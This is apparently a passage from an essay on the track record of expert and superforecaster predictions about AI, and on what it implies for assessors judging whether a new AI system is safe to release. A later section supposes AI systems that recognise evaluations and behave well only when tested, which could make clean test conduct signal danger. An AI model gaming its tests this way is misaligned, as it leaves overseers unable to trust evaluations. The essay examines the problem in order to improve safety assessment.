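| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Specialists came closer than superforecasters on all four, but the results surprised them too. On the olympiad forecasts, the specialists had a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible score. All four misses came from underestimating how fast language models would improve, so someone who was wrong about one was likely to be wrong about the others.

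Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting too much progress, and this time the specialists were further off. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the specialists.

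Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The participants' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals' forecasts and may have slightly outperformed the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

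Tetlock's political experts had also been less accurate than extrapolation rules. But extrapolation was easier in his tournament, because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks.

### Other forecasts of test scores

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment that included two of the same benchmarks, which the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, while the superforecasters' were still too low. This suggests that people who know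 the field learn more from a surprise, but two years of forecasts on a few tests are weak evidence.

Specialists' forecasts were still too low in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a survey that closed on December 20, 2025. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. A reader pointed out that earlier models had solved one each, but three different problems in total, which makes the jump less dramatic than it looks.

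In April and May 2026, the same panel also forecast a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate drops below 80 percent. The record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The rise from 1.5 hours was more than four-fifths of the increase the median expert had expected by December.

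The most successful set of forecasts came from a less distinguished group. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest newsletter asked its readers and followers to predict the best scores at the end of the year, and 421 answered. Most had some experience with AI, usually five years or less. Epoch AI, a research organization, compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
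|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Two of the five forecasts were almost exactly right, and only the one for Cybench was badly off. The accuracy was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath score from 2 to about 24 percent. The median forecast was about 30 percent too low before the announcement and about 10 percent too high after it, so the errors partly canceled out.

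Many respondents also gave ranges that they were 80 percent sure contained the result. Across the five benchmarks, about 81 percent of these ranges did. This is limited evidence of good calibration, because the ranges for each benchmark were all predictions of the same number. If the FrontierMath score had been 70 percent, for example, many of the 132 valid ranges for it would have missed together.

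Respondents did worse on questions outside the benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had supplied an outdated starting figure, but this explains only part of the error. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. Respondents also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the biological, chemical and nuclear risk from its models to "high", which it did. That rating was the company's own judgment, so it is a less objective outcome than a test score.

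A short horizon alone doesn't explain why the good benchmark forecasts were accurate. The panel in late 2025 also looked only a year ahead, compared with two or three years in the tournament, and its median expert's forecast was much too low.

### Beginners in a laboratory

Language models score highly on biology tests, which has led to fears that they could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site tested how much the models help with the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a laboratory without instruction. Half, chosen at random, could use the leading language models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The main outcome was whether a participant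 completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the success rates.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
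| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Assumed by the trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Deeper knowledge of laboratory work was therefore associated with worse forecasts, perhaps because virologists have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But the groups were small, and the differences were not statistically significant.

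With so few successes, the true success rate could be from about 1 to 13 percent with language models, and from about 2 to 15 percent without them. The forecasts of 16, 27 and 40 percent for people with the models were clearly too high. The overall forecast of 12 percent for people without the models may have been about right.

The trial is much less informative about how far the models multiplied a beginner's chances. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five of the trial's tasks and estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of finishing the core tasks by 1.32, with a plausible range of 0.69 to 2.35. Dividing each group's median forecast with the models by its median forecast without them gives a rough idea of the effect it expected. The virologists came closest to the estimate, with a multiple of 1.33, while the superforecasters expected the models to double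 the success rate.

Biologists have also underestimated AI systems. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists. The median respondent thought language models would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. When the researchers ran the comparison, they found that the models already matched such a team.

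People therefore underestimated how well the models would do on a written test and overestimated how much they would help beginners. No single correction fixes all of the forecasting errors. An analyst who had learned from the 2022 tournament to raise every forecast about AI would have raised the 27 percent forecast for the laboratory trial, where the actual figure was 5 percent. Raising only forecasts of test scores and lowering forecasts of practical effects would have helped with the trial but made the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and for revenue worse.

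### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked programmers to predict how AI would affect the speed of their own work. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use.

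For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, programmers in one study expected to need 76 minutes with it. They actually needed 119, but after the study they believed they had needed 80. Specialists were even further off, with 54 machine learning experts predicting 62 minutes and 34 economists predicting 61.

The programmers could generally tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated about 0.6 with the actual times. They could probably do this because programmers find out how long every task takes. But they do each task only once, so they never see how long it would have taken the other way. A manager who never learns how rejected applicants would have done has the same difficulty.

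METR (2025) thought that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much sounder conclusion than "AI slows down developers". The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 percent, and the programmers knew their projects unusually well, which left less for AI to add.

AI tools soon improved, and METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that AI now cut the original group's time by an estimated 18 percent and the new group's by 4 percent. Both confidence intervals included zero. The true savings were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without it. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. If programmers leave out the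 tasks where AI helps most, the experiment can't measure that help, much as court records can't show how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but that its data were very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. The 2025 slowdown is therefore out of date. It is less clear whether people have become better at judging the effect. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

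### Predicting and choosing experiments

AI researchers have to guess which ideas will work, because testing them all would cost too much. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) compared researchers' guesses with those of a trained system. Each question described two methods from a published paper, such as two ways of getting around a model's safeguards, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks.

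The system was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, trained further on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons and given a tool for finding related papers. It competed against 25 researchers in language processing, who were divided into panels of five, each assigned a topic its members knew. On 45 pairs of ideas, the panels' majority votes were right 48.9 percent of the time and the system was right 64.4 percent of the time.

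The researchers were right on 22 of the 45 pairs and the system on 29, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Counting only the best researcher on each topic raises the human score to 60 percent, but Wen and colleagues chose those researchers using the same 45 pairs, which inflates their score. The evidence for the system's ability is stronger than the evidence for its lead over the researchers, because it was right on 77 percent of the full set of 1,585 pairs.

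The researchers didn't agree with one another much more than chance would predict, either. Individual answers matched the panel's majority 75 percent of the time. Five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69 percent of the time, because each person's vote counts toward the majority.

GPT-4.1's accuracy depended on training on past outcomes. Without it, the model was right about 52 percent of the time. This figure may understate the untrained model's ability, because Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, reversing the order of the ideas, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Even so, the result resembles the older findings on formulas fitted to past outcomes. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to much smaller models, aiming to shortlist ideas before anyone tests them.

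In practice, researchers see the result of one experiment before they choose the next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well people and AI models make these choices, using eight problems in AI research. A person or a model proposed each experiment, and a separate AI agent wrote the code, ran it and reported the result. Each attempt had 40 hours on one powerful chip. At least two experts tried each problem, 24 in all, and only the best human attempt counted.

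The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as those best attempts, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. If an expert needed all 40 hours to reach a certain score, a model that efficient would need about 17 hours. An attempt cost about $280 on average for the model and about $9,100 for an expert. The experts worked in their own field and saw the result of each choice before making the next, conditions that usually favor good judgment.

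The experts still did some things better. The strongest began by measuring how much a score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment. The problems came with a clear and quick way to score progress, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half. That drop could be due to chance, since there were only four problems, and no experts tried the harder version.

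Jaffe and Sherburn also had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. One naive rule, repeating the last score, had an error of 0.61 times the usual change from one experiment to the next. Random variation makes an error below about 0.21 on the same scale impossible. The models' error was about halfway between these two figures. Nobody asked the experts to make the same predictions, so we don't know whether the models' better choices came from better forecasts.

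### Accurate forecasters and long-term risk

In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Accuracy therefore did not show whose views on long-term danger deserve more trust, although the Forecasting Research Institute had hoped it would. Thirty-eight questions measure a person's skill only roughly, so a weak relation would be hard to detect.

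The laboratory forecasts gave a similar result. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median answer was 0.3 percent among all forecasters and 0.18 percent among the 15 who had predicted the trial best. This difference is much smaller than the disagreement within the whole group, where the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent.

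Nearly all the scored questions about AI concerned what systems could do or how much people gained from using them. Some of Wen's pairs compared methods for making models safer, but the outcome was still a benchmark result. None of these studies scored a forecast of whether a particular system would cause harm once people were using it. The forecasts also cover only about five years, in which AI improved very quickly, so the tendency to underestimate test scores might not last if progress slowed. The next large group of tournament questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The specialists gave this a 9 percent chance and the superforecasters 1 percent.

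## What assessors of a new AI system can take from this record

An assessor who decides whether a new AI system is safe enough to release is forecasting harm, and nobody has yet scored enough of these forecasts to show who makes them well. AI companies and their outside reviewers therefore rely on judgment in several parts of the assessment, including some where the result looks like a measurement.

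### Probabilities inside a safety case

A safety case splits a broad claim, such as "releasing this system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack", into narrower claims that people can examine separately. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how sure a reader could be of the broad claim. Some of the narrower claims need little judgment. For example, anyone can check whether the system scored below a set level on a collection of hacking tasks. Others are forecasts, such as the claim that the company would take the system offline within a day of the safety claim becoming false, which depends on whether its executives would accept the cost.

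Barrett and colleagues considered a fragment of the case with seven parts, all of which have to hold. If the parts are independent and each holds with probability *p*, they all hold with probability *p*⁷. For that to reach 95 percent, each part must have a 99.3 percent chance of holding. If each has a 90 percent chance, the chance that all seven hold is only 48 percent. The 99.3 percent figure is enough even if the parts are not independent, because each part then has a 0.7 percent chance of failing, and the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of those seven chances, 4.9 percent.

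People who say they are nearly certain are often much less accurate than they claim. Suppose a written case has seven parts and assessors give each a 99.3 percent chance of being true, which gives a 95 percent chance that all seven hold. If claims they rate this highly are in fact true 95 percent of the time, the chance that all seven hold is only 70 percent.

Barrett and colleagues propose getting the probabilities from a panel of language models playing experts. The panel follows the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. It had 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist, and stopped after five rounds or once the answers were close together. On 100 questions from Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, who in some cases had six more months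 of news.

This procedure is cheap and outsiders can repeat it, as intended. But the panel's good calibration may come from hedging, since it gave less extreme probabilities than the humans. Copies of one model are also likely to share its mistakes, whatever roles they are assigned. Barrett and colleagues gave more weight to panelists whose answers changed least between rounds, which rewards consistency rather than accuracy. The questions were about general news, so the results are weak evidence of how well the panel would judge a safety claim.

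### Asking the staff

AI companies also set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards or a fuller assessment. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored so high on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the results could not settle whether it had reached a threshold. For its February risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The main question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

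METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so all 16 people could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40 percent. Staff could see from the survey's title and introduction what decision it was for. The table with the main question was also labeled as covering abilities "we don't expect to see".

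Five people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them, and four then agreed that the chance was below 50 percent, while the fifth never answered the question directly. METR saw only summaries of these conversations but found no sign of strong pressure. The procedure is still lopsided, because anyone who misread the question and answered "unlikely" kept that answer.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. It had tested the model itself, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It also distrusted staff surveys because programmers in its own trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

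### A threshold at twice the speed

Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns how much AI speeds up the company's own progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) described the speedup from AI as significant but still short of double.

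METR read a private version of that report, which was less definite. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "about two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

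Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence may have been true. But readers couldn't tell from it how close the company was to the threshold. On September 22, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model and its tests, again reported no sustained doubling due to AI. By early November, Cotra reports, the company was stating in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that the company had already met it. The definition counts progress the company expects as well as progress it observes, so the company can meet the threshold based on a forecast.

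METR's own estimate also relied heavily on judgment. Most of its team concluded that by October, Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. A trend fitted to benchmark scores gave 1.9. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most fit the data about equally well. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put the average speedup in their own work at 12 times, but that is a different quantity, and people have misjudged it before. Outsiders can't easily check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

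The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls threshold decisions "a function of vibes", although he thinks most turn out well. In one exercise, expert teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology problems, and graders gave no team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not reached the company's higher biological threshold, but wants to know what score would have meant that it had.

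Anthropic grades much of its reasoning in words. The August report rates severe, widespread and undetected misalignment (harmful aims that nobody intended) in the company's models as "very unlikely". It supports this with four narrower claims graded "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The combined strength of those claims depends on how much they overlap. Suppose an assessor starts from even odds, and each line of evidence cuts the odds of danger to a third of their previous value. Four independent lines bring the odds to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1 percent. If the four overlap so much that they are worth only two independent lines, the odds are 1 to 9, or 10 percent. An assessor combining them in her head could easily arrive at either number.

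### If feedback did not save the experts

One could read the record as a reason to deeply distrust assessors of catastrophic risk. Most of the bail judges and clinicians did worse than a formula, despite having experience and at least some feedback. These assessors have no feedback, so on this view they deserve even less trust. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition support this view, because they have neither a long series of similar cases nor quick news of their mistakes.

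Having no feedback may be only slightly worse for an assessor's judgment than having poor feedback. Many of the experts who predicted less accurately than statistical formulas already had poor feedback, such as the managers who never heard what became of the applicants they rejected. Sieck and Arkes found that even good feedback often fails to reduce overconfidence. The record also doesn't show whether assessors' estimates should generally be adjusted up or down, since specialists underestimated AI systems' test scores but overestimated how much the systems would help beginners in a laboratory.

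The evidence against expert judgment is strongest on how certain experts say they are. The doctors who overestimated the probability of pneumonia still knew which symptoms mattered, and Cooke's panelists knew their fields but mostly gave ranges that were too narrow. An assessor's judgment that one system is riskier than another may be useful even if her estimate of "99.3 percent" is unreliable.

### Losing to a rule is not the same as being useless

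On a more generous reading, the experts' losses to rules matter only where someone can fit a rule. Nearly all of the rules in these studies needed either past outcomes or familiar cues. Goldberg's average clinician had a validity of 0.28, which is worse than the formula's 0.44 but better than nothing.

Suppose that 10 of 100 AI systems are unsafe. An assessor correctly rejects six of the ten and wrongly rejects 27 of the 90 safe ones. She approves the other 67, of which four are unsafe, so an approved system has a 6 percent chance of being unsafe, compared with 10 percent before the assessment. If a regulator has no better method, that reduction is worth having, even though it means rejecting 27 safe systems. But a 6 percent chance is still far higher than people would accept for an aircraft.

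This reading is logically correct, but it doesn't justify trusting any particular assessor. Einhorn's pathologists gave severity ratings that had almost no relation to survival, and a patient couldn't have known this from their manner. Without outcomes, we can't tell whether an assessor resembles them or Goldberg's clinicians. The inference from "no rule can be fitted" to "no rule can be used" is also too quick. Tetlock's political experts predicted less accurately than plain extrapolation, and Dawes's equal weights could be set without outcomes.

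### Rated parts and a fixed sum

Dawes's work suggests having experts rate separate parts of the problem and combining their ratings with a rule fixed in advance, as in the Denver dispute over police bullets. This relies on experts to notice and rate relevant facts, which they have done well, but not to combine them, the step at which they have most often failed.

Suppose a company can release only one of three AI systems. The assessors agree to score each system from 0 to 10 on three cues, with higher scores meaning safer: its lack of dangerous skills, how well its safeguards withstand testers' attacks, and how well it behaves in tests for deception and sabotage. Before any scoring, they write down what would earn a 2 or an 8 on each cue. Three people then rate every system without conferring, and a clerk averages their ratings for each cue and adds up the averages.

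| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of dangerous skills | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Strength of safeguards | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Clean conduct in tests | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 17 | 16 | 13 |

System A comes first because of its excellent conduct. A committee discussing the three systems might have reached the same answer, or it might have forgotten A's dangerous skills after an impressive demonstration, whereas the sum gives each cue the same weight every time.

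Adding the scores lets a high score on one cue make up for a terrible score on another, but a system with no working safeguards should perhaps fail however well it behaves. Assessors can deal with this by setting a minimum for each cue, as long as they do so before they see the ratings.

Nobody knows the validity of such a rule, but it would depend on how well each cue predicts safety and how strongly the cues correlate with each other. Suppose that, across many systems, each of the three cues correlates 0.30 with how safe the system proves in use and 0.20 with each of the other cues. The equal-weight formula then gives a validity of 0.90 / √4.2 = 0.44. About 64 percent of the systems that the rule puts in the safer half would belong there.

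Now suppose that clean conduct in tests in fact goes with danger, so its correlation with safety is −0.30, while everything else stays the same. The validity becomes

(0.30 + 0.30 − 0.30) / √4.2 = 0.30 / √4.2 = 0.15.

Only about 55 percent of the systems in the rule's safer half would belong there, barely better than chance. The rule is as consistent as before, so it makes the same mistake about every system. If the assessors knew about the reversal and subtracted each conduct score from 10, the totals would be 9 for A, 16 for B and 17 for C, and the system that had come first would come last.

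### Why a clean result can point the wrong way

An AI system may react to being tested. It can get a clean result because it is safe, or because it recognizes that it is being tested and behaves well for that reason. A parole board doesn't have this problem when it scores a job record, which can't react to being scored, so the board doesn't have to worry that a steady job will start to predict crime.

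The invented figures below show how this could reverse what a cue indicates. Of 100 systems, 80 are safe and 20 are unsafe. Safe systems sometimes make mistakes in tests, and 26 of the 80 show some misconduct. The columns differ only in whether the unsafe systems can recognize tests.

| | Unsafe systems don't recognize tests | Unsafe systems always recognize tests |
|---|---|---|
| Clean result | 54 safe, 6 unsafe | 54 safe, 20 unsafe |
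| Some misconduct | 26 safe, 14 unsafe | 26 safe, 0 unsafe |
| Share unsafe among clean results | 10% | 27% |
| Share unsafe among the rest | 35% | 0% |
| Correlation of a clean result with safety | 0.31 | −0.30 |

A full reversal requires every unsafe system to pass and a third of the safe ones to fail, which are rather extreme assumptions. If the unsafe systems recognized only enough tests to pass as often as the safe ones do, the result would be uninformative, and the validity of the three-cue sum would be 0.29. But an assessor who sees only the test results cannot tell which of these cases applies.

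By 2026, developers were treating models' ability to recognize tests as a practical problem. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its August assessment that its models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. The system card that Mowshowitz reviewed has a section on the model's remarks about being graded. Such remarks are only partial evidence, since a model could recognize a test without mentioning it.

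The assessors could also leave out the doubtful cue. The sum of the other two has a validity of 0.60 / √2.4 = 0.39, so dropping clean conduct lowers validity a little if the cue was good and raises it a lot if the cue was reversed. With these numbers, dropping it is better once the chance of a reversal is above about 18 percent. In the invented comparison, the company would then release system B, with 11 points to C's 10 and A's 8. The assessors could instead replace the cue with one that is harder for a system to fake, such as how often monitors catch misconduct in ordinary work. That helps only if the system cannot detect when it is being monitored.

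### A ranking without a probability

Even if all three cues point the right way, system B's total of 16 out of 30 does not measure how likely it is to cause a disaster. All three systems may be dangerous, or all three harmless. A company that can choose to release none of them needs to know which, and a safety case usually has to establish this.

Converting a score into a probability requires data on outcomes, and for rare disasters it requires a great deal. If a system has a chance *p* of causing a disaster each year, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly *e*^(−*np*), which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*. The sample objective in Buhl's sketch of a safety case is a risk below one in ten million a year. To be 95 percent confident that a system meets it, we would need about 30 million system-years without a disaster. Running a million copies for a year would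 give only a million system-years, and these would probably not be independent, since copies of one model are likely to fail together.

Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecaster. If the forecaster has been wrong on one in 20 of the days she called sunny, we can be 95 percent confident in her next sunny forecast. That figure comes from her track record, and developers writing a safety case have no such record. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers might do better with a weaker claim, such as a stated limit on the probability of a given amount of damage. A weaker claim is easier to support, but someone still has to estimate that probability.

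A ranking is more useful when one of the systems already has a record. If a new model scores no worse than its predecessor on any cue, and the predecessor has been in wide use for a year without serious harm, an assessor has some reason to expect the same of the new model. Anthropic argues partly this way, using experience with its earlier models as evidence about newer ones. It also lists the argument's main weakness, that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. A year without serious harm also can't establish that the yearly risk was tiny. The argument is therefore less convincing for a large jump in ability, where assessors need it most, than for a modest upgrade.

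### Understanding in place of a track record

Engineers have a good reply to this record. A bridge designer can approve a new kind of bridge without a statistical rule fitted to past collapses, because she understands how bridges carry loads.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, make a version of this argument. They point out that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout development, and that testing is only one step among many. They criticize much of the work on AI safety cases for treating a system as safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it at release. This criticism is serious because a system that recognizes a test can pass it without behaving the same way in use.

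But the bridge designer also has a track record, for parts and materials instead of whole bridges. Laboratories have broken thousands of steel samples, so she knows how much load a beam can take and how much that varies. She also has equations that predict the load on each beam, and other engineers have checked those equations on other structures. Her understanding lets her apply the record from old cases to a new one.

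To do the same for an AI system, an understanding of its workings would have to let assessors predict how the system will behave in conditions that differ from the tests. It would have to include the limits beyond which those predictions fail, as an engineer knows the temperature at which steel weakens. It would also have to give some assurance that nothing it leaves out could cause the harm. An explanation of good behavior constructed after the fact does none of this. Psychiatrists had detailed theories of their patients, but these did not make their forecasts more accurate than those from a points table.

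AI developers are probably closer to this for some claims than for others. Feakins and colleagues mention changing a model's training to limit its knowledge of weapons. The mechanism there is fairly simple, because a model that never learned a procedure is less able to teach it. Testers can also try to extract the procedure from the model. It is much harder to say how a change in training affects a model's aims. The researchers who tried to pick the better of two published methods in their own field were right 48.9 percent of the time, which suggests that specialists often can't predict even how an engineering choice will affect a benchmark score.

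Anthropic's own grades are consistent with this. In the August report, Anthropic gives a grade of "unlikely" to the claims about hidden misalignment that rest on earlier models and on its alignment assessment, but only "somewhat unlikely" to the two that rest on how training works.

### What assessors can do now

Assessors can start building the missing record by writing down predictions before each test. An assessor might expect a new model to finish between 30 and 50 percent of a set of research tasks, and commit to treating anything above 60 percent as crossing the threshold. That would answer Mowshowitz's question about what number would have counted. It would also prevent a company from deciding, after seeing the score, that the threshold was meant to be higher.

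Some recorded forecasts already exist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared with it, which included forecasts of a future model's results. He also notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That forecast now looks too low, and we can learn from it because Greenblatt gave numbers; a forecast of a "moderate" speedup would have been too vague to check.

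Assessors should also give their ratings separately, before any discussion. Suppose each person's rating has an individual error of about two points, plus an error of about one point that everyone shares, perhaps because they all believed the same misleading demonstration. One assessor's typical error is then √(1 + 4) = 2.2 points. Averaging four assessors' ratings reduces it to √(1 + 4/4) = 1.4, and averaging 16 reduces it to 1.1. Averaging can't remove the shared error, so adding more assessors never brings the typical error below 1.

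METR recommended that Anthropic survey more people. The arithmetic supports this up to a point, but after the first dozen or so, a few outsiders who don't share the company's assumptions would probably help more than further colleagues. Barrett and colleagues also want people from outside the company to look for flaws in its safety case. METR's other suggestions are easy to adopt. The survey should use neutral wording and let people give any percentage, or at least offer an answer such as "below 1 percent". If the company checks some answers, it should choose them at random rather than check only the worrying ones.

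Calibration questions, which Cooke uses to weight experts, would show whose probabilities deserve attention. AI companies can supply many, because they hold results that most assessors haven't seen. An assessor could give ranges for an unreleased model's score on a new benchmark, the hours testers needed to break a safeguard, or the number of work sessions last month in which monitors found misconduct. Ten or 20 such questions can expose someone whose ranges are far too narrow, but they can't establish the 99.3 percent that Barrett's safety case needs for each part. By the same arithmetic as for quiet years, that would take about 430 statements at that level of confidence in a row without a mistake.

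The best calibration questions closely resemble the decision, and experiments can supply some of them. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours of working time to make the same program run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The study covered one task in a small field of research, so it can't establish how fast a whole company is moving. But the staff whom a company surveys about its thresholds could predict the result of the next such experiment before it begins and learn within weeks how close they were.
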